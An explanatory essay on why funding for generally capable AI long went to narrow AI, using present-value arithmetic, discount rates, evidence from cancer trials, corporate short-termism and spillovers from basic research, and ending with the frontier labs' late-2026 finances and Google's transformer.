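# Who pays for generally capable AI: financial payback, patience and investment horizons

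## Generally capable AI and the problem of paying for it

Generally capable AI is artificial intelligence that can learn and do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Researchers usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and contrast it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one task or a few related tasks. The field's founders in the 1950s had general AI in mind, but most of the money and careers since then have gone into narrow AI. One common explanation is that for decades nobody could tell funders when, or whether, a general system would pay for itself, so people who needed their money back by a particular date invested elsewhere.

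### General and narrow AI

A system that learned bookkeeping one week and organic chemistry the next, without engineers rebuilding it in between, would be a clear example of generally capable AI. Scholars disagree about how much such a system must be able to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its thinking. The paper's test covers ten kinds of ability taken from human intelligence testing, with 100% standing for AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since replaced both. The computer scientist Pei Wang emphasizes learning. In his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), he says a general system need not be able to solve every problem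 now, as long as it could learn to solve any of them with the right experience.

The definitions measure ability and leave out earnings. For the question of money, that omission matters more than the differences between the definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Companies can still sell a model that falls well short of AGI.

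AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, is the standard example of narrow AI because it could only play Go. Researchers at Google DeepMind later drew up a scale that rates AI systems by skill and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies AlphaGo on that scale as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means skill at the 99th percentile of people.

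The term AGI exists because the field changed direction. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that think and learn as people do, and according to Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, he expected to have them within months. Wang dates the turn to specialised problems to the 1970s and 1980s. In *Eye on the Prize*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson (1995) described a field that had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", each highly competent in one area. The few researchers who wanted to return to the original goal needed a new name for it, because "artificial intelligence" now covered chess programs and medical diagnosis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) credits Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with proposing "artificial general intelligence" as a book title in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already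 used it.

### Payback, horizons and patience

Payback is the income or other return that repays the money put into a project. A bakery that buys an oven for $20,000 and makes an extra $5,000 a year with it gets its money back after four years.

An investment horizon is the time within which a funder needs its return. The Futurism article *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reported on a panel of technology investors at a 2018 conference in Prague. The panellists agreed that venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies mostly with other people's money, want that money back with a profit in five to ten years and no later.

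Patient capital is money whose owner can wait many years for a return, or doesn't need one. For example, a pension fund supplies patient capital when it buys a young forest that it plans to fell in thirty years.

The forest's payback is much easier to predict than AGI's. Thirty years is a long wait, but trees grow at known rates and timber has a market, so the fund can estimate roughly when it will fell the trees and what the timber will sell for. Somebody paying for AGI research in 1985 or 2005 could estimate neither the date nor the value of the payback. Even an owner willing to wait thirty years may refuse a project that might take sixty or never pay off.

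### The financial explanation and its three claims

The explanation is that when payback is distant and has no set date, the work goes to those who can wait, and everyone else moves to narrower problems. This combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Few organisations will try to build generally capable AI while nobody can date the payback.
2. The organisations that do try will share certain traits, above all a payer who can wait or who wants something other than money from the work.
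3. Once general systems bring in revenue, research agendas will change. Newcomers will take up whatever approach is earning, and the organisations already at work will lean towards what customers buy.

Voss and Jovanović write that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers work directly on AGI, and they put much of the blame on incentives. Academics have to publish, and companies have to produce impressive demonstrations or beat people at some game to raise their next round of funding. Even a well-funded AGI project can fall into what they call the "Narrow AI Trap". Under pressure to show progress soon, engineers work out how to solve a benchmark themselves and build that solution into the program, which raises its score without improving its ability to learn.

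Peter Voss runs Aigo.ai, a company that pursues AGI by a different route from the language models behind ChatGPT, so his complaint about funding is partly that it goes to his rivals. The head count also depends on his definition. Voss and Jovanović count work only if it is an identified step in a detailed plan for AGI, and on that basis they exclude generative AI research, including ChatGPT. A looser rule would give a much larger number, and anyone surveying AGI projects must first decide what counts.

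The investors in Prague gave the same explanation. "Investors only fund something when they see the end of the tunnel," said Marian Gazdik of the start-up network Startup Grind, and he thought the end was very far off in AI. Jakub Kotowski, who led AI work at MSD Global Software Engineering, believed the wait was too long even for companies the size of Google and IBM. That was doubtful even then, because Google had bought DeepMind, whose founders' stated aim was general AI, in 2014. The panel concluded that governments would have to pay. Some members suggested that governments give the money to private managers such as themselves, and Futurism's reporter advised readers to be skeptical of that suggestion.

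Pennachin and Goertzel's 2007 book chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the narrowing of AI to the difficulty of the problem rather than to money. Researchers tried to build general systems and failed, and AGI acquired a bad name, as if it were a perpetual motion machine. Wang also gives the recognised difficulty as part of the reason. Pennachin and Goertzel's examples support their explanation, and neither involves impatient investors. Doug Lenat started Cyc in the mid-1980s to write down all of human common sense in formal logic, but the job proved enormous and the project soon drifted from its general aim. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was government-funded, and many AI researchers still concluded from its failure that building general systems was a bad idea.

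Some researchers may also have done narrow work because they believed it would lead to general AI. Pennachin and Goertzel say this belief was behind much of the narrow AI of their time. They think it mostly mistaken, because the best way to build one ability in isolation is often a poor way to build it as part of a whole mind. Nilsson was more hopeful, and expected generally capable programs to use specialised ones as tools, as people do.

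It is hard to tell whether researchers left general AI because the problem was too difficult or because the payback was too distant, since nobody can predict when a problem will produce income if nobody knows how to solve it. The best evidence is probably the behavior of patrons, governments and rich companies, which could wait longer for a return. They should have given up at about the same rate as everyone else if difficulty alone drove researchers away, and stayed longer if distant payback was a large part of the reason. The return of researchers to general AI after 2022 is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT was both a source of income and a sign that the problem had become easier, and either could have drawn people back.

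### Who pays, and what they get for it

Five kinds of payer matter for generally capable AI. A profitable company pays from its existing earnings and seeks better products, lower costs or new sales in return. A venture investor gets its return through an exit, a sale or stock-market listing that turns its stake into cash. A government gets public benefits such as defence, health and economic growth, and recovers some of the money through tax. A university gets publications, grants, students and reputation. A private patron, either a rich individual or a foundation, donates the money and gets only the result or the satisfaction of having backed it.

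These returns come on very different schedules, and one deal can involve several of them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Observer, in *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), reported that existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock, which is a straightforward exit. The company sold new shares for about $79 billion. The $2 billion was a very small share of Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, so most of the early backers had yet to turn their shares into cash. Separately, seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or cloud services, so they can earn a return from its orders whatever happens to the stock.

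### Late 2026

The frontier labs, which train the most capable general models of their time, now have large revenues. In the quarter to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The better-known figures are run rates, which extend a recent period's sales over a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The two companies count revenue differently, and one strong month can inflate a run rate, so the quarterly figures are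 the safer guide.

Revenue on that scale does not amount to payback until it exceeds what the companies spend. Anthropic is close to breaking even on its ordinary operations. Ehsan reports an operating profit of $974 million for the June quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the September quarter. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Mint, in *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026), attributes most of it to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar obligations. OpenAI is further from breaking even. Forlini writes that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), puts its commitments to buy compute, the processing power that trains and runs its models, at around $750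 billion by the end of the decade. OpenAI says the $130 billion or more on its balance sheet lets it plan for the long term. At the 2026 rate of cash use, $130 billion would last a little under three years.

The Prague investors imagined that a funder would earn nothing until somebody had built AGI. But OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2023, a few weeks before it released GPT-4, which scores 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Customers wanted a general system long before it was complete. Funders of language models can now see when income arrives, but they can only forecast whether it will cover the cost.

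People pursuing other routes to AGI have no such income. Wang complains that many now take AGI and language models to be the same thing. His list of active projects includes ChatGPT, but also Cyc, which is still going after some forty years, and ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. ACT-R is one of a family of designs called cognitive architectures. Voss and Jovanović, who favour these designs, conceded in 2023 that none had shown enough commercial promise to attract much money. Some investors will nevertheless fund companies before they have anything to sell. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs, start-ups that do long-term AI research. Together they had raised $23 billion, although fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

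## How delay and risk reduce what a project is worth

Investors in neolabs accept a long wait and uncertain odds for a chance at a very large return. Economists compare such bets by calculating their present value, the amount of money today that is worth as much as an uncertain payment later. The calculation uses only four numbers, but when the wait is long, a modest change in one of them can make a good project look hopeless.

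### The present-value formula

If money can earn 10% a year elsewhere, $100 grows to $110 after one year and $121 after two, so a certain payment of $121 in two years is worth $100 now. In general, a dollar that earns a yearly rate r grows to (1 + r)^T dollars after T years, so a certain dollar due in T years is worth 1/(1 + r)^T today. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a funder marks down a future return.

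A research project adds risk. Suppose it pays a prize of V dollars if it succeeds, and the chance of success is p. On average it brings in pV, and marking that down for T years gives

value = pV / (1 + r)^T

The project is worth doing if this value is at least as large as its cost. For each dollar of cost, then, the prize must be at least

(1 + r)^T / p

V includes only the part of the prize that the funder keeps, so it leaves out any benefit that goes to other people.

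If a project has a one in ten chance of success (p = 0.1), the prize must be $10 for every dollar spent to break even, even with no delay, because each success has to cover its own cost and, on average, the cost of nine failures. The table shows the prize needed per dollar when the funder also has to wait.

| Discount rate | Payback after 5 years | Payback after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13 | $27 |
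| 10% | $16 | $67 |
| 30% | $37 | $1,900 |

A funder with a 30% discount rate needs a payoff nearly three times as large as a funder with a 5% rate does when the wait is five years, and about seventy times as large when it is twenty. Funders with very different rates can therefore agree about most short projects and still disagree sharply about long ones.

Halving a project's chance of success doubles the prize it needs. Waiting about fourteen more years has the same effect at a discount rate of 5% a year, as does waiting about seven more years at 10% or less than three at 30%.

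### Who uses which rate

A discount rate has to cover what the money could earn elsewhere. Investors also raise the rate for projects that tend to fail when the rest of the economy is doing badly, because they can't remove that risk by holding many projects. The chance that a particular experiment won't work belongs in p.

Governments use some of the lowest rates. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), British officials discount short-term proposals at 3.5% a year above inflation. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, and since 2018 the Treasury has ignored anything more than 125 years away. In HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), independent reviewers break the 3.5% into 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer in future and an extra pound will matter less to them, and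 1% for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the benefits.

The US government has recently become less patient. In April 2025 the White House budget director revoked the 2023 discounting rules and restored those of 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). In a webinar on the federal BRIC program, the consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) told applicants for disaster-resilience grants that the rate was "back at 7%" and that they would have to show stronger and more immediate benefits. To break even, a twenty-year project with a one-in-ten chance of success must return about $20 per dollar invested at the British rate and $39 at the American rate. Research agencies seldom do this calculation for individual grants, so the official rates are only a rough sign of how long a government will wait.

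In theory, companies should accept any project that returns more than their cost of capital, which is the return their lenders and shareholders expect. In practice they require a higher return, called the hurdle rate or discount rate. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, measured the difference using transcripts of large companies' calls with stock analysts. In about 7,000 figures from 3,000 companies in 20 countries, discount rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of slides on the same research, includes the example of Intuit, an accounting software company that in 2014 put its cost of capital at 9% or 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

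A margin like Intuit's does little harm to short projects but much more to long ones. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of success, raising the required return from 9.5% to 15% increases the payoff needed per dollar invested from $16 to $20 over five years, and from $61 to $164 over twenty. Gormsen and Huber also report in *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025) that most companies use a single rate in all their present-value calculations, so a laboratory has to meet the same required return as a new warehouse.

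Inertia probably explains some of the margin. Most of the companies change their discount rates less than once in five years. The cost of capital in the United States fell between 2002 and 2020 while hurdle rates moved much less, and the average gap grew from 3 points to 5. Distrust of forecasts may also explain some of it. Rasmusen (1992) reports a survey of large American companies in which 80% of respondents thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high, and 37% thought the exaggeration was deliberate. But raising the discount rate is a poor way to correct for exaggeration, because it penalizes long projects more than short ones. An increase from 10% to 15% cuts the value of a five-year project by a fifth and that of a twenty-year project by nearly 60%, whereas halving every forecast treats both alike.

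Venture investors, who have a deadline of five to ten years, commonly ask for a return of around 30% a year. The $1,900 in the table probably overstates the prize they require, because they may well apply the 30% to the plan in which the company succeeds. The rate would then already include the risk of failure, and dividing by p would count it twice. Without the division, the prize for a twenty-year project is $190 per dollar invested, which is still more than any ordinary business can offer.

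### Stages, early sales, huge prizes and rivals

The formula assumes that the funder spends the whole cost on the first day, but few funders do. Suppose a project costs $100 million, takes twenty years and has a one in ten chance of success, and the funder's discount rate is 10% a year. If the funder pays everything at the start, the prize has to be about $6.7 billion to justify the cost. Suppose instead that a first stage costs $10 million and shows after five years whether the approach is promising, which happens one time in five. The funder spends the other $90 million only on a promising approach, and half of those succeed. The overall chance of success is still one in ten, but the funder usually stops after spending $10 million. Its average cost, discounted to the start, is about $21 million, and a prize of about $1.4 billion is enough.

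Most of that saving comes from the right to stop. If the funder postponed the $90 million but was certain to spend it, the cost in today's money would be $66 million. Economists call the right to continue or stop an option, and it is most valuable in long, doubtful projects where the spending comes mainly late. But its value depends on a cheap, informative early stage, which general AI in 1985 didn't obviously have. Cyc's backers could watch its store of common-sense facts grow for years without learning whether a larger store would produce human-like thinking.

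Sales along the way also make a project worth more. If the same $100 million project earned a reliable $8 million a year from its third year to its twentieth, those earnings would be worth about $54 million today at 10%, and the prize it needs would fall from $6.7 billion to $3.1 billion. OpenAI earns this kind of early income from ChatGPT subscriptions. Early income strongly favours long projects, but only those that produce something useful before they are finished. It is also worth much less to an impatient funder. At 30%, the $54 million falls to about $16 million.

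A funder can also be paid before a project has any customers, by selling its stake. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes this point about ordinary shares. If other investors believe that a company's slow project will pay off, the share price rises now, so even a shareholder who plans to sell next month gains. This depends on share prices reflecting the company's prospects. When prices also move because of trades unrelated to the business, investors may demand a higher return for holding the shares, which raises the cost of capital for everything the company does.

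A large enough prize can justify almost any delay. A billion dollars spent on a twenty-year project with one chance in ten of success needs a prize of $67 billion at a 10% discount rate, less than a twentieth of what investors thought Anthropic was worth when it listed. At 30% it needs $1.9 trillion, more than that entire valuation. A bigger prize helps short projects just as much, but AGI is one of the few distant goals for which anybody can plausibly name a prize in the trillions. However, the prize V and the chance of success p are then both guesses. An imagined prize of $7 trillion would justify the same billion at 10% with a chance of only one in a thousand, and nobody has a record of earlier AGI projects to check either number against.

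The risk of being overtaken by a rival reduces the value of long projects more than short ones. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) models this risk as a fixed chance each year that a better invention makes the existing one worthless. If that chance is 5%, a five-year project has a 77% chance of reaching payback before it is overtaken, and a twenty-year project has a 36% chance. At a 10% discount rate, this risk raises the payoff needed to justify each $10 spent from $16 to $21 for the five-year project and from $67 to $188 for the twenty-year one. Competition can also make projects start sooner, since a company that would prefer to wait ten years for cheaper computers may begin at once if it thinks a rival won't wait.

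### Patience and beliefs about the date

Equally patient funders can disagree about T, the number of years until a project pays off, and for AGI their estimates differ enormously. Suppose two funders both use a 10% discount rate and give their project a one-in-ten chance of success. If one expects AGI in 8 years, it needs a prize of about $21 per dollar invested. If the other expects it in 40 years, it needs about $450. The first will probably invest and the second probably won't.

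Funders with different required returns and timelines can also reach much the same decision about AGI. One that requires 30% a year and expects AGI in 8 years needs a prize of $82 per dollar invested, while one that requires 5% a year and expects to wait 40 years needs $70. The first funder's shorter expected wait largely offsets its higher required return.

A company that pays for AGI research isn't necessarily patient, because it may be impatient and expect AGI soon. Its other investments are a better guide, since a patient funder should also want to invest in forests and slow-acting drugs, while somebody who merely expects AGI soon has no reason to. The timing of its investments also helps, because a technical breakthrough shortens the expected wait only for AGI, whereas a fall in interest rates makes every long project more attractive. When Marian Gazdik told the Prague panel in 2018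 that the end of the tunnel was very far off in AI, he was estimating the wait, T. Another investor with the same deadline but a shorter estimate could have put money in.

Most people are unsure when AGI will arrive, and this uncertainty makes a long project worth more than its average date suggests. Suppose a funder thinks that 8 years and 40 years are equally likely. At 10% a year, a certain wait of the average 24 years would require a prize of $98 per dollar. The right method is to average the project's value in the two cases, which lowers the required prize to $41, the same as for a certain wait of about 15 years. Nearly all of the value comes from the case in which AGI arrives early. So an investor can think that AGI is probably decades away and still have a good reason to fund it now. The possibility that it never arrives lowers p.

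### Evidence from cancer trials

It is hard to show that delay discourages investment, because nobody keeps a list of the research that companies decided against. Budish and colleagues addressed this problem by studying cancer medicine. Doctors classify cancers by organ and stage, which gives a full list of patient groups that companies could try to treat, including those they ignore. The length of the delay is also predictable, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants proof that a cancer drug lengthens lives, so trials take longer when patients live longer.

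Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. A biotechnology company paid for a 3-year trial of a drug in patients whose cancer had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment in patients whose cancer had not spread.

Budish and colleagues matched survival records to a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Those with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers that had not, and fewer than 500 for cancer prevention. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost hardly changed the pattern.

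That could simply mean that early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, so the economists looked at cancers in which long survival doesn't force a long trial. These were leukemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood cell counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug works. Among these blood cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials, and overall they had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. If blood cancers were easier to study for some other reason, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. But for the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had about the same number.

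These results show that delay reduces research, but a sensible government would also prefer quicker projects, so the economists compared publicly and privately funded trials. For the same 10-point rise in survival, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and privately funded trials by about 13%. Of roughly 120 trials that ran longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all received public money. The six cancer-prevention drugs that the FDA had approved fit this pattern, because each relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

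Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion, because of slow trials. They call the estimate rough, with a plausible range of $7 billion to $172 billion. It includes losses that would remain even if companies were as patient as society. They also estimate that an extra year before a drug reaches the market lowers research spending on it by between 7% and 23%. For comparison, an extra year lowers the present value of a project by 9% at a 10% discount rate, although spending need not fall by the same percentage as value.

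Excessive impatience and patent law could each lead private companies to avoid drugs that take a long time to test, and the cancer data can't separate the two effects. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before they begin trials, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. A drug that needs 18 years of trials has about two years of protection left, plus a partial extension that the law allows.

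The patent effect probably applies poorly to AI, where companies can keep many of their methods secret and start selling within months. The surrogate endpoint carries over better. A measure that is available early, and that payers accept as a sign of later success, can attract private money to work with a distant goal. Benchmark scores and subscription revenue may serve as such measures for AGI. A poor surrogate would attract money just as well, but Budish and colleagues stress that the gain depends on the measure tracking what it stands for.

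### Managers and the stock market

Economists have argued for decades about whether the stock market makes companies impatient. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can cut good long-term projects to improve this year's profits even when investors understand exactly what is going on. This counters the usual objection that investors would recognize such cuts as harmful, so the company's share price should fall.

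In his model, investors see a company's earnings but not everything behind them. Managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping investments that outsiders don't notice, such as extra service that would keep customers loyal. Next year's earnings fall by more than this year's rose. Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, so an extra dollar of earnings now pushes up the share price. Managers care about that price because they may face a takeover, need to issue new shares, or have pay that depends on it.

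The hurdle rate h that such managers apply follows from

1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − w)] × [1 + wa/r]

Here w is the weight managers put on today's share price, and a is how much an extra dollar of earnings this year raises the earnings forecast for each later year. A yearly gain of a that lasts forever is worth a/r today, so a small change in earnings can move the price a lot. If managers ignore the share price, w is zero and the hurdle equals r, as it should. With illustrative values of 10% for r, 0.05 for w and 0.2 for a, the hurdle rises to 27%.

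Investors expect this padding and subtract it when they value the company. Managers pad anyway, because if one stopped, investors would still make the deduction and undervalue the company. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everybody would be better off if managers stopped padding and investors trusted them, but each manager would then have a reason to start again.

The economist Michael Jensen had pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, which he took as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that prices would rise in his model too, because if managers approve only exceptionally good projects, an approval is very good news. Jensen also pointed to young companies such as Genentech, which had high share prices while they lost money. Stein accepted the example but thought it had little bearing on older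 companies. A start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so a is close to zero and the pressure is weaker.

Stein's model shows that short-termism is possible among rational people, not that it is common. He admitted that the model would be hard to test, because the investments at risk don't show up in company accounts. Some survey evidence is consistent with short-termism. In a comparison from the 1980s that Stein cites, American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine company goals, and Japanese executives ranked it last. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* mentions surveys in which managers gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets, but it also gives reasons for doubt. American companies' spending on research and development had reached a record, and share prices were very high compared with current earnings, which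 would be odd if investors cared only about the next few quarters.

Those figures count against the idea that American business as a whole has stopped investing for the future, but they are weaker evidence about very long projects. A company can increase its research budget every year while moving the money to work that will pay off sooner, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because accounts usually report research spending as a total. High hurdle rates don't prove that managers are short-sighted, either. If Gormsen and Huber are right, many companies left their rates unchanged while capital became cheaper. An outdated rate lowers the calculated value of a twenty-year project just as much as an equally high rate set by short-sighted managers.

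## Who captures the gains from basic research

A discovery can pay off quickly and still be a bad investment for the company that made it if most of the money goes to others. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that its funder can keep. A spillover is the value that others receive without paying for it.

If a discovery is worth W to everybody together and the funder keeps a share s, the prize V in the present-value formula is sW. For each dollar of cost, the discovery must then be worth at least

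(1 + r)^T / (ps)

to the world. Take a project with a one-in-ten chance of success, payback after five years and a 10% discount rate. A company that keeps the whole value needs a discovery worth $16 per dollar spent, and a company that keeps a tenth needs one worth about $160. Patience helps only a little here. Even with a discount rate of zero, the second company would need $100. A government or donor that counts everybody's gains as its own return would need $10 at that rate.

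### Why companies underinvest

Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to basic research in 1959. Basic research aims at understanding, and its results are often useful outside the business that paid for them. A company with one product line can use few of them, so Nelson expected the companies willing to fund basic research to be those with "a broad technological base".

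He also argued that total spending on basic research would be too small. A sensible company spends on basic research until the last dollar brings back just a dollar. If other people benefit from that dollar too, it is worth more than a dollar to society. So if companies pay for any basic research at all, that is a sign that the country should pay for more, as long as public laboratories can do the work about as cheaply.

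Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. It costs a lot to produce and very little to copy, so any buyer can become a competing seller. Patents only partly solve this. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. To capture the full benefit, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, any inventor whom the result prompted to test related metals, and everyone who benefited from those tests. No patent law could secure all of these payments. Staff who change employers also take information with them. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers, who are the hardest to charge.

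Arrow also argued that when a company manages to keep a discovery to itself, part of the discovery's value is wasted, because society gains most when everybody can use existing information for free. He concluded that governments or other funders who don't depend on profit would have to pay for much research.

In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his first paper, published nearly half a century earlier, but admitted some mistakes. He had assumed that nobody could patent a scientific finding, although American courts had allowed a patent on purified human adrenaline early in the twentieth century. He had also pictured basic scientists as indifferent to practical uses. Studying the transistor changed his mind, and he came to include computer science among the fields that seek deep understanding with practical problems in view.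 A company in such a field may capture more of the gains than he first thought. He still believed that patents on science do harm, because their owners can shut out other researchers, and technology advances fastest when many people try competing ideas.

### Research as a way of learning from others

Some companies do basic research themselves, although they would leave it to universities if Nelson and Arrow were fully correct. In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990, reprinted 2009), Rosenberg called basic research "a ticket of admission to an information network". Part of Rosenberg's explanation is that published science is free to read, but a company has to employ scientists to understand it and judge which findings matter, and good scientists keep up by doing research themselves.

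*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) sets out a theory of research spending in which a company's own research builds its ability to use outside knowledge, which economists call absorptive capacity. Spillovers reduce what a company earns from its own discoveries but increase what it can learn from those of others, provided it has the staff to do so. If the second effect is stronger, an industry with more spillovers may spend more on research.

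In *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2021) found that patents that cited published science were worth only about 3% more to the companies that owned them, although other inventors cited those patents much more often. The benefit was smallest in crowded fields, where many rivals could read the same papers. Being the first to use a finding halved the estimated loss from crowding, and companies whose own staff published more were more often first.

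Being first does not guarantee that a company will capture the gains. Merck's scientists knew the relevant chemistry, and in 1987 the company released lovastatin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. Parke-Davis then studied the shape of Merck's molecule and designed a more potent one, which became Lipitor. Once Merck had shown that the approach worked, a follower needed to do much less research of its own.

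In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer followed 3,807 American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015 and counted how often each company's own patents, and its rivals' patents, cited its scientific papers. Companies published more when their own inventors used the work and less when rivals did. On average, about two citations in a company's own patents offset three by rivals. The researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect, but the result held when they looked only at changes in rivals' patenting that came from tax credits. Citations by rivals also grew faster than internal ones. In the published version (2021), they conclude that companies that become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science will probably shift spending from research to development.

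### The decline of science in large companies

That shift had been under way for decades. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), matched more than 4,000 listed American companies to about 450,000 scientific articles by their employees, from 1980 to 2006. The average company that published produced roughly 60% fewer papers a year by 2006, while the average number of patents doubled. Some of the fall came from new companies that did little science, but companies with established research programmes also cut their output by about 25% per decade. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. The losses were concentrated in highly cited papers and leading journals.

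A company might publish less because research has become less valuable to it, because research has become more expensive, or because it has become more secretive. The economists used share prices to distinguish between the first two explanations. If research had become more expensive, companies that already had a stock of it should have become more valuable. Instead, for companies with established programmes, the stock market value associated with one paper fell from about $900,000 to $295,000 between the first and second decades. In the early years, acquirers also paid extra for companies with a record of scientific papers. By the later years they paid nothing for that record, although they still paid for patents.

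Secrecy didn't explain the decline in company publishing well either. A secretive company should hold back its applied findings first, but the decline was steepest in journals that mostly carry basic research. Science hadn't become less useful, since patents cited it more than before and the papers they cited were no older.

So the private value of doing science fell while its value to invention didn't. The economists are less sure why. Companies could more easily buy inventions from universities and start-ups, faced more competition, and had narrowed their range of businesses, which by Nelson's reasoning should make basic research less useful to them. Shareholders may also have become less patient. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and narrower companies, but the 2018 paper leaves the causes open. Because investors and managers both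 came to value science less, the 2018 paper suggests that research directors were responding to the market rather than misreading it, though a market can be short-sighted too.

The data end in 2006, a few years before companies such as Google began hiring large numbers of AI researchers. Google was the kind of company Nelson thought would pay for basic research, since better language processing could improve its search, translation and advertising.

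### Google and the transformer

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so engineers can divide the work among many chips. The researchers wanted better machine translation, and they trained their best model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. They also released their code. Any well-equipped university group could repeat the work, which made it very hard for Google to keep the gains to itself.

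OpenAI adopted Google's transformer design within a year of its publication. Radical Ventures, an investor in several of the companies that followed, describes OpenAI's decision to go "all-in" on ever larger transformers as a bet on an unproven approach. The transformer paper's eight authors all eventually left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal the press valued at about $2.7 billion.

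OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the quarter to September 2026, all of it from products built on transformers. That figure greatly overstates what Google lost by publishing the transformer design, because it is revenue rather than profit. Much of the value went to customers, and much of the money went to the companies that supply chips and data centres. Google is one of those suppliers, and it owns part of Anthropic.

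Google also gained from the transformer directly. It began using a transformer called BERT in its search engine in 2019, and its Gemini models are transformers. Because the design was public, thousands of outside researchers improved it, and Google could use their improvements. The original paper also drew on outside research, since researchers at the University of Montreal had published the key idea of attention in 2014. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, but no lawsuit over it is publicly known.

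It is hard to tell how much of Google's loss came from publishing the method. Google had the method, most of its inventors, the data and the chips for several years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it didn't release a comparable chatbot first. Arrow's paper contains a possible reason. Suppose a company earns $80 million a year from an old product, and an invention that replaces it would earn $100 million. The company would gain only $20 million a year from the invention, while a newcomer would gain the whole $100 million. Google, unlike OpenAI, earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions could replace many searches.

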